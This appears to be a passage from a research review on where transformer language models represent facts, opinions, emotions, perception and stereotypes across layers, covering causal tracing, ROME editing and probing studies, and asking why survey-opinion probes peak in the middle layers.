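1. In the early and middle layers, MLP blocks add information about the Eiffel Tower to the vector at "Tower". This is the last token of the subject, and the first position at which the model has the whole name.
2. The words "is in" shape the vector at the last token of the prompt, which comes to represent that a location should follow.
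3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token read the vector at "Tower" and carry over "Paris".

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence for the first step with a method they call causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's token vectors before the first layer, so that the model usually lost the fact. They then restored one original vector at a time and measured

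$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise})$$

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the vector at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

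Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) described the other two steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They stopped the last token in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J from attending to chosen words over a range of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words had its effect in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35–45%.

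Geva and colleagues also passed the vector at the last subject token through the unembedding. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject were related to it. Removing the output of ten early MLP blocks reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. For 68% of prompts, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the prompt's last token.

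### What newer studies confirmed and corrected

Most of this early evidence came from GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The early layers at the last subject token had a large effect in every family. In most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP blocks accounted for most of this effect, as in the earlier studies. In Qwen models, early attention also had a large effect, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts there.

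That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In one of their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the most important attention layer in its noisy state reduced the effect of restoring a vector by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer, so their case relies mainly on the results of switching off attention outputs at the last subject token. Without early attention, however, the vector at "Tower" contains nothing about "Eiffel", so no MLP block could retrieve the city. Attention could therefore be essential even if the MLP blocks stored every fact.

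*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows this kind of dependence in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring only the first layer's attention output had an effect of 0.24, restoring only the next eight MLP blocks had an effect of 0.78, and restoring both had an effect of 0.94. No single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03.

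Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured the layer by which a model finishes processing the subject's tokens. They used 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 for Qwen3 8B. For each fact, they copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all later layers, so that those layers couldn't change them, and found the earliest layer they could copy from with the model still answering correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, at relative depths of 0.14 and 0.22.

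A vector can be ready for later layers to use well before it contains the answer in a readable form, so a probe may not be able to read "Paris" at layer 5. When the vector at "Tower" is frozen, attention heads and MLP blocks at the last token can still contribute to the recall. Geva and colleagues found that for 30% of the answers that attention produced in GPT-2 XL, a head's weights already linked the subject to the answer. The share of related words at the last subject token also kept rising through the layers.

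Hochman and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject. In 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen, this set skipped at least one layer. In about 80% of cases in each model, they found a second set that also worked but ended much deeper, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama. It is unclear whether the models use these second sets in normal operation, but their existence is evidence against the idea that each fact has one layer.

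The wording of a prompt also affects which layer a fact is traced to. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of". The same method gave layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. Tracing a single fact to a single layer is therefore unstable, though an average over hundreds of prompts may be stable.

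### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a store that returns a value $v$ for each key $k$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the key $k_*$ that represents the Space Needle, finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

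Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from keys in Wikipedia text, keeps the change to other facts small.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well editing that layer works, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing found where the facts were. Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

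ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relation when they used other editing methods and measures of success, so the lack of variation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They found a clearer relation only when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, and even then, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early to middle layer worked better.

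Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing any step that recall depends on, wherever the fact is stored. Results for diffusion models are mixed. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another. These correlations compare averages for whole layers, so they could be high even if tracing an individual fact did not help locate where to edit it.

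Researchers should not use a depth curve to choose where to intervene on opinions. In Llama 2, steering the late attention heads did not change the political slant of the text, even though ideology was still easy to read from those heads. As with facts, the choice of layer mattered a great deal, but how well a layer could be read did not predict the effect of intervening there.

However, the comparison is loose because an edit changes one answer about one subject, while a group's opinions cover hundreds of questions and have no single correct token. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research covers only facts, which leaves open whether the results about location in the model apply to other kinds of learning.

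### Simple and difficult concepts

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, propose that models process simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They trained linear probes on every layer of nine Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen models, using nine datasets with yes-or-no labels about facts, emotion or reasoning. To compare the curves, they divided the accuracy $\alpha_i$ at each layer by the accuracy at the layer before:

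$$\beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}}$$

The "jumping point" is the relative depth of the first layer where accuracy rises by at least 10% ($\beta_i \ge 1.1$). The "converging point" marks where accuracy levels off, with changes below 3%. The jumping point depends on how sudden the rise is, so a curve that climbs from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 5% has no jumping point.

The models quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy on Cities, a set of simple statements about cities. Accuracy on film reviews and sarcasm also rose suddenly and settled in the intermediate layers. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and did not reliably pass 0.7. The curve for group opinions rises steeply before the halfway point and looks most like the curves for Cities and film reviews.

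The link between difficulty and depth is weaker than the proposal suggests, partly because Jin and colleagues classified datasets as easy or complex by how early the probes succeeded. They also measured difficulty independently, by asking three chat models the questions. By that measure, CommonClaim, a collection of general claims, was the second hardest dataset, with an accuracy of 0.65. Probe performance on it still levelled off in the shallow layers, so Jin and colleagues count it as easy. Performance can level off early because a task is simple, or because later layers add nothing a linear probe can use.

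Depth also depends on the kind of fact. These probes detect whether a complete statement is true, while in the recall studies a model supplies a missing word. Judging an answer may need more layers than preparing a subject's vector. For example, Armstrong and colleagues read the correctness of answers at relative depths of 0.56 to 0.70.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Some knowledge comes from the prompt instead of the training data. In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write passages that either contradicted what Llama models had learned or gave new information. They then measured how much better a probe's predictions were with a layer's vectors than without them.

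The upper layers contained more of this knowledge than the lower ones. In the lower layers it was mostly at the tokens for the relevant entities, and towards the top it spread to other tokens. When irrelevant passages followed, the intermediate layers gradually lost some of it.

A survey prompt may supply the fact that the respondent lives in the South, but whatever the model contains about Southern opinion comes from training. A probe that identifies the region in the prompt and a probe that predicts how Southerners answer may therefore have different depth curves, even at the same token. Knowledge also spreads from entity tokens to other tokens, which is a reason to expect probes at the last token to detect it in later layers, whatever it is about.

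### Emotion at two depths

Two studies from 2025 disagreed about which layers represent emotion. Di Palma and colleagues found emotion in early layers and sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, in later ones, while Tak and colleagues found emotion in the intermediate layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, started from these results and resolved the disagreement by varying the prompt.

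Maheswaran and Desarkar trained linear probes to tell six emotions apart from the residual stream at the last token. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, among other models, and presented each text either alone or with an instruction to identify the emotion. These are the probes' accuracies on tweets and on descriptions of events, with layers counted from 1:

| Text and prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 26 | Layer 32 |
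|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, no instruction | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Tweets, instruction | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Events, no instruction | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Events, instruction | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

For the same tweets in the same model, accuracy first peaks at layer 4 without the instruction and at layer 26 with it. This difference is larger than most differences that researchers report between kinds of knowledge.

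Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that an instruction makes the emotion useful for predicting the next word, so the model keeps and strengthens it up to the last layer, whereas without an instruction later layers can replace it with something more useful. But in their control, a longer instruction with the same purpose gave a curve for tweets that never rose above 0.58, almost the same as with no instruction. So asking for the emotion is not enough by itself, and the exact words before the last token seem to matter. The last token's role also differs between the two conditions, since a plain tweet ends there, while after an instruction the model is about to name an emotion.

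The emotion vectors are more consistent than the depth curves. Maheswaran and Desarkar extracted a vector for each emotion from texts written by a language model, then used it to pick which of two texts from another dataset matched the emotion. These vectors worked about as well as vectors extracted from that dataset itself. For happiness in event descriptions, the vector from the generated texts was right 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the vector from the event descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the best layers were in the upper half, but their exact positions are uncertain because the best of 32 layers was chosen for each emotion.

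### Colour, pitch and taste

The distances between a model's vectors can resemble human perception even though the model has learned from text alone. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) tested this in four open models, using colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions. A typical prompt was a request to describe the colour with a certain hexadecimal code. At each layer, the study measured how well the distances between last-token vectors matched human similarity judgements, as Robbani did for social groups.

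For colours, the match with human perception was weak in the early layers, best in the early to middle ones, and weaker again towards the end. At the peak, the colour vectors in Llama 3 8B formed a circle much like the human colour wheel. The match for taste peaked earlier and was noisier. Pitch formed a smooth arc in the intermediate layers, but the arc lost its shape in later ones. Emotion stayed comparatively stable through the later layers.

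Singh and Chopra describe perceptual structure in general as transient, but their emotion results are an exception. The prompts may partly explain the difference. An emotion prompt ends with the emotion's name, such as "Afraid", so words with similar meanings can produce similar vectors at any depth. A hexadecimal color code has to pass through several layers before the model can relate it to red or green.

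Geometric fidelity for social groups resembles the emotion result more than the colour result. In Mistral-7B, it changed little from the second quarter of the layers to the last. But Robbani averaged over attention heads, while Singh and Chopra used the residual stream. Either measure could also fall without making a linear probe less accurate.

### Events, stereotypes and beliefs

Social knowledge includes what usually happens between people. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five language models on pairs of sentences made from the same words in a different order. One sentence in each pair was either impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") or just unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"). The models gave the other sentence a higher probability in 96% of the pairs with an impossible sentence and 78% of the pairs with an unlikely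 one.

Linear probes on the models' sentence vectors showed the same gap. Accuracy for impossible events reached the ceiling in late layers, and in some models by the middle layers. Accuracy for unlikely events generally rose above chance later and stayed below the ceiling. In MPT, the largest of the five models, some middle layers did better than the late ones.

The impossible and unlikely pairs may test different things. In the impossible sentences, an object acts on a person, and a probe could detect that without knowing what teachers and laptops do. Detecting that would not help with the nanny and the boy, who are both people, and probes trained on the impossible pairs did lose accuracy on the unlikely ones. Unlikely events are also closer to survey opinion, since both depend on how common something is among people.

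StereoSet, the best-known test for stereotypes, mainly measures vocabulary, although stereotypes may seem most similar to group opinions. It pairs sentences such as "The Hispanic is usually dirty" and "The Hispanic is usually clean". In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026), probes on GPT-2 Small had to decide which sentence in a StereoSet pair was the stereotype. A probe that used only the token vectors from before the first layer was right 73% of the time, and one that used the outputs of all attention heads in all 12 layers was right about as often.

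The network therefore seems to add nothing to the probe's accuracy in this model. If the sentences differ by one word and the stereotype is usually the more negative sentence, a probe can succeed by recognising unpleasant words. This result would place stereotypes at a relative depth of zero without showing that the model associates those words with a group.

D'Souza also silenced the neurons that contributed most to the probes' accuracy. In Llama 3.2 1B, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype fell only from 58.2% to 57.7% (50% means no preference). Robbani patched single heads and got similarly weak results for group identity.

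Attributing a belief to another person is also a different task, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) concerns how models keep track of beliefs. A model has to get a person's belief in a particular situation from the prompt, like the knowledge that Ju and colleagues studied, but it has to get the views of Southerners mostly from training. It could be good at one and bad at the other, so depth results for tracking beliefs would not apply to survey opinions.

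### Comparison on one scale

The table gives the main results as relative depth, grouped by the position they were read from. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Knowledge | Study | Model | What the study read | Onset | Peak or plateau | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group opinions | Jahanparast and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, last token | 0.31 | 0.47 | stays level |
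| Party of a tweet's author | Tam | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, last token | by 0.16 | 0.44 | rises slowly |
| Emotion, events with instruction | Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, last token | first layers | 0.50 | stays level |
| Emotion, tweets with instruction | Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, last token | first layers | 0.81 | stays level |
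| Emotion, tweets without instruction | Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, last token | first layers | 0.13 | falls slightly |
| Colour | Singh and Chopra | Llama 3 8B | distances, last token | – | early to middle | fades |
| Facts, answer extracted | Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | attention heads, last token | – | mostly 0.50–0.94 | – |
| Facts, effect of restoring | Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | residual stream, last subject token | – | 0.31 | effect moves to last token |
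| Facts, subject ready | Hochman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | all subject tokens | – | 0.14 | no more work needed there |
| Values | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MLP output, every token | early layers | 0.44 | falls or fluctuates |
| Plausibility of events | Kauf and colleagues | five models | sentence vectors | – | middle or late | falls in MPT |
| Knowledge from the prompt | Ju and colleagues | Llama models | several tokens | entity tokens first | upper layers | grows |
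| Stereotypes | D'Souza | GPT-2 Small | token vectors | 0 | – | no gain from layers |

There is no good evidence that opinions reach the last token later than facts do. The depths of 0.14 for facts and 0.47 for opinions come from the same model but measure different things. The 0.14 is where the model no longer needs to process the subject's tokens, and the 0.47 is where a probe can read the answer shares at the last token. Opinions may even reach the last token earlier than facts, since the heads at that token that link subjects to answers in GPT-2 XL are mostly in the upper half of the layers. This comparison is rough too, because GPT-2 XL is a different and much older model.

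The freezing test of Hochman and colleagues would allow a direct comparison. A researcher could freeze the vector at "South" after layer 5 and check whether the model still gives its usual answer for Southerners. The test would need questions on which the model's answers differ clearly between groups, because naming a different group often changes the answer very little. If those differences remained after freezing at layer 5, the model would process group names about as early as the names of towers and politicians.

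Part of the difference between emotion and opinion is probably real, since the studies applied linear probes to the same token in versions of the same model, yet emotion was already fairly readable at layer 4. As with partisan tweets, single words such as "furious" can reveal the answer in early layers. The emotion and opinion curves are more similar in later layers. For event descriptions with an instruction, emotion accuracy rose from 0.72 at layer 12 to 0.81 at layer 16 and then stayed level, and the opinion probes level off at almost exactly the same point.

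Differences within a single study are the safest to accept because the method stays the same. For example, colour structure fades more than emotion structure, and probes detect impossible events in earlier layers than unlikely ones. The wording of the prompts and sentences may partly explain both differences.

The choice of model may affect depth as much as the kind of knowledge does. Both the subjects of facts and the values that Zhang and colleagues studied appear deeper in Qwen3 8B than in Llama models of the same size. Comparing facts in Qwen with opinions in Llama would therefore make the facts look deeper than comparing both in Llama would.

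## Why opinion knowledge appears in the middle layers

Nobody has directly tested why probes on 32-layer models start to predict survey answers well between layers 10 and 15, or why they do equally well in every later layer. There are four main possible explanations: combining the group and the question takes several layers, middle layers have the most general features, late layers work on predicting the next token, and the pattern partly reflects how researchers measure it. More than one can be true, and some explain only the rise or only the plateau.

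### Combining the group and the question

In the prompts of Jahanparast and colleagues, the group comes before the question. Attention heads cannot read later tokens, so the vector at "South" contains no information about the question. The model can combine the group and the question only at a later token, and a head can copy from a token only what earlier layers have computed there. The model therefore needs a few layers before the last token can hold a forecast.

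Copying both pieces to the last token would still not be enough. Suppose the vector there were simply a group part plus a question part, $x = a_g + b_q$. For a question with two options, a linear probe would then give

$$\log\frac{\hat\pi_{gq}[1]}{\hat\pi_{gq}[2]} = (\theta_1 - \theta_2)\cdot a_g + (\theta_1 - \theta_2)\cdot b_q$$

The group term is the same for every question, so if the probe put Southerners above Northeasterners on the first option of a question about guns, it would do so by the same log-odds on abortion, taxes and every other topic. The gap between real groups changes direction from one question to another. To predict that, the vector must contain something that depends on the combination of group and question, which an MLP block or an attention head has to compute. A researcher could test for this by checking, at each layer, whether the probe's predicted gap between two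 groups varies across questions as the survey gap does.

Some evidence suggests that information travels this way. The blog post *What gives you away* studied how models infer traits of their users from small edits to a message. The effect of an edit was concentrated around the edited words in early layers and spread in later layers to tokens that both versions shared. The test used only the pairs of messages with the largest effects. Robbani patched the heads of Mistral-7B one layer at a time, at the token that gives the group's identity. The strongest effect came from a layer between 8 and 15 for five of the six types of group, and from layer 1 for the sixth, race and religion. None of these effects stayed significant after correcting for the choice of the best layer and for repeated questions about the same pair of groups.

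This explanation only gives the earliest layer at which opinion knowledge could appear. Llama 3.1 8B finishes processing the subject of a fact by about layer 5, and every layer has heads that could carry a group's name to the last token, so the mechanism doesn't require opinion knowledge to appear as late as layer 10.

Moving the group after the question would test how much assembly matters. The prompt could end with "The respondent lives in the South. Answer:". Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than later layers do, so early heads could easily attend to "South". If the distance between the group and the answer delays the forecast, group information should appear at the last token several layers earlier. If the rise in group information stays between layers 10 and 15, something else sets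 its depth.

### A general stage of abstraction

The rise may have little to do with opinions. Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed four stages of processing:

1. The first layers join fragments of words into whole words and names. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one model received as "Libert" and "arian".
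2. Up to about the middle, layers build features from the context. Probes improve a great deal here, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. After about the halfway point, layers turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that add noise.

Opinion knowledge rises in the layers where the second stage of Lad and colleagues' framework should be. They call the framework tentative and say that its stages overlap.

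Middle layers also do well on tasks unrelated to surveys. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from each layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by an average of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

They linked this to compression. For a set of vectors $Z$, let $p_i$ be the share of the total that belongs to the $i$-th eigenvalue of $ZZ^\top$. The entropy is

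$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Vectors spread evenly over 50 directions have an entropy $S$ of $\log 50$, and vectors along a single direction have an entropy of 0. So $e^S$ is a rough count of the directions in use, much like intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. The entropy of a prompt's tokens dips in the middle layers of Pythia models, which predict the next token, but stays high in BERT, which uses context from both sides of each token.

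Image models showed a similar split. The best features were in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, but features improved up to the last layer in four models that do not predict patches in sequence. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-item prediction causes the middle-layer peak, which is plausible, although AIM was the only image model in the comparison trained that way.

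Their results only partly match the opinion curve, because their clustering got worse in the late layers and the opinion probes did not. This may be partly because clustering compares whole vectors, while a trained probe can ignore most of a vector.

Other work suggests that more abstract content appears in later layers. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models learn which response went with each nonsense word, such as "baf", then reversed all the rules without notice. Lower layers identified the word, and middle to higher layers represented which set of rules applied. In an informal series of probing experiments on the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, properties of single objects were clearest in layers 2 to 7, relations between two things in layers 8 to 12, and analogies among four things in layers 10 to 15. How a group answers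 a question is a relation between two things. Layers 8 to 12 are at relative depths of 0.29 to 0.43, close to where opinion information rises.

But difficulty alone does not seem to push processing deeper. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that Llama 3.1 70B did not rely more on late layers for harder mathematics or for questions with more steps. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, got a similar result for Qwen 2.5 models on tasks ranging from everyday language understanding to competition mathematics. Both studies measured how much the layers matter, which can differ from where a concept becomes readable.

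Prompts in other languages can help test for abstraction. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes multilingual models in which the similarity between languages grew until about three quarters of the depth and then declined. A researcher could train opinion probes on English prompts and apply them to Spanish translations. If middle layers represent opinions in a general form, the probes should transfer best there and less well near the top, even if new probes trained on Spanish did well at every depth.

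### Late layers and the answer letter

Later layers may add little opinion knowledge because they mostly help select the next token. Csordás and colleagues compared the size of each layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 70B with the size of the residual stream it is added to. The relative contributions shrank sharply around the middle of the model. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the current prediction, but it hardly changed how the model processed later tokens.

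They also replaced single tokens' vectors with an uninformative average in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the opinion study. In an arithmetic example, this changed the answer only when done in the first half of the layers. If survey prompts work the same way, the information the last token needs about the South has to reach it before about layer 16. A rise between layers 10 and 15 would then come just before that point. Replacing the vector at "South" at each layer in turn would test this.

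Late layers may mainly refine the final prediction in many transformers, including ones that don't represent opinions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found this pattern in most of the protein models it tested.

None of this requires later layers to preserve opinion information on purpose. Layers add to the residual stream, so if $\Delta_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds, a fixed probe direction $\theta$ gives

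$$\theta \cdot x_{32} = \theta \cdot x_{15} + \sum_{\ell=16}^{32} \theta \cdot \Delta_\ell$$

The probe's reading stays the same as long as later layers add nothing along $\theta$. If they do, a probe trained on layer 32 can often find a slightly different direction that avoids the additions. Later layers could still cancel the information, but training puts little pressure on them to do so unless the information interferes with predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in much of the first half tended to cancel part of the existing residual stream, while those after the middle strengthened it. This also fits a plateau, but their measure covers the whole vector and could miss the loss of information along a single direction.

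Late layers can reorganise vectors without losing information. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances among vectors resemble distances on a tree, with lower scores meaning a closer resemblance. The median score in the middle layers was 0.995 or 0.996 for every kind of text. In the final layer it was lower, ranging from 0.549 for mathematics to 0.676 for code.

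The best evidence about answer letters comes from Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They gave Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B four-option school science questions and trained probes to identify the option the model would choose. Probes at the line break after the last option could do this in the middle layers, but probes at the tokens just before the answer could do it well only in late layers.

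Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while keeping the options in the same order, and applied the original probes. In the middle layers, the probes at the line break still identified the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Near the answer, late-layer probes identified only the new letter. The models seem to select an option first and retrieve its letter afterwards. Patching the directions that these probes use changed the answer only at the bracket immediately before the letter.

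The model may link popularity to an option's position in some layers and to its letter in others. Survey options normally have letters in order, so "the first option is popular" and "A is popular" predict the same shares. Because researchers train a new probe for each layer, the opinion curve would stay flat even if the model switched from one representation to the other. Shuffling the letters in the survey prompts and reusing the trained probes would reveal such a switch.

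Two details fit this explanation less neatly. Survey shares are readable at the last token by layer 15, but the winning science option became readable there only in late layers. A group's answer shares may be partly predictable from the question before the model has chosen an option. It is also unclear how late the answer letter enters the computation. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) discusses "correct letter heads", which attend from the final token to the answer letters and promote the right one. Wong and colleagues cite it as locating important heads for the letter in the middle layers.

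Asking the model for free text instead of an answer letter would separate its knowledge of opinions from its choice of letter. The prompt could ask for a sentence about what most Southerners think, or for the percentage who favour each option. If the late layers only convert a forecast into an output, the rise in probe accuracy should stay between layers 10 and 15 while the late layers change. The probes should still be trained to predict the survey shares rather than the model's reply, because Liu and colleagues found that written percentages and letter probabilities measure different things.

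### What the curve may be measuring

The curve could also have this shape because probes learn about the question and hardly anything about the group. In *No answer needed*, probes predicted, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a factual question correctly. Their performance levelled off in the intermediate layers, much as the opinion probes' does, although the task involved no social groups. This explanation should be taken seriously because a probe at layer 11 of Mistral-7B could barely rank groups within a survey question.

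The two kinds of knowledge can be measured separately. Let $m_q$ be the average of all 22 groups' answer shares for question $q$, and $d_{gq}$ the group's difference from that average:

$$\pi_{gq} = m_q + d_{gq}$$

One set of probes would predict $m_q$ from prompts that leave out the group. Another would predict $d_{gq}$ from the full prompts, with a guess of zero as the baseline. If only the first set's performance rises between layers 10 and 15, the rise reflects an understanding of questions rather than a combination of group and question. This experiment should come first because it needs no new data and determines what remains to be explained.

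The choice of token to probe also matters. The results of Wong and colleagues suggest that a forecast could form at the line break after the options and reach the last token in a later layer. A curve for the last token would then show the layer where the forecast arrived rather than the layer where it formed. Probing every token from the group to the answer would show where it forms.

The choice of component has a fairly small effect on the depth at which the signal appears. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention weights of several models to make retrieval-based answers more reliable. The residual stream usually worked best, and the best layers were in the middle for most models, with exceptions such as a 90-million-parameter Falcon model. For the distances between groups, however, Robbani found that the best head in a layer beat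 that layer's residual stream in 183 of 186 comparisons. That advantage held at nearly every depth, so it does not by itself change where the signal appears.

### Larger models

Most evidence suggests that a deeper model spreads similar processing over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In the middle layers, this angle shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so doubling the number of layers would roughly halve the angle.

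Hu and colleagues estimated where Qwen 2.5 models switch from building features to refining the output. One estimate is the relative depth at which layers start to strengthen the existing stream. The other is where the logit lens has moved at least halfway to the final prediction, measured by KL divergence. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding:

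| Model | Layers | Start of strengthening | Logit lens halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The first estimate has no clear trend with size. The two estimates differ too much for either to give a precise boundary, and Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable.

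The best layer for detecting a single concept can still differ widely between models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The best layer was at a relative depth of 0.976 in Gemma 2 9B but 0.304 in Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer also moved from late to early as model size increased, apart from the smallest model, while in another family it stayed in the middle. These figures show only where the probes scored highest, so if scores are nearly equal across layers, a tiny difference could move the best layer across most of the model.

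The informal experiments on Llama 3.2 3B also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and showed two peaks instead of one. Relations and analogies were clearest in layers 12 to 16, less clear after that, and clear again in layers 25 to 33. Qwen 2.5 72B had the same two peaks, but DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model of a different design, did not. According to a reader's comment on the post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the best probe for Llama 3.3 70B is at layer 22, between the two peaks, so the two-peak pattern may not apply to every kind of content.

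"Middle" could therefore mean two places in a large model. The second peak coincided with the layers that best represented content from about 100 words earlier in the text. Survey prompts also spread the relevant words over some distance, so opinion knowledge might rise near the second peak. Layers 25 to 33 of 80 also overlap with layers 25 to 38, the range predicted from relative depth in the smaller models. Probes on an 80-layer model could check this. They should cover attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, because the two peaks were most distinct in those outputs.
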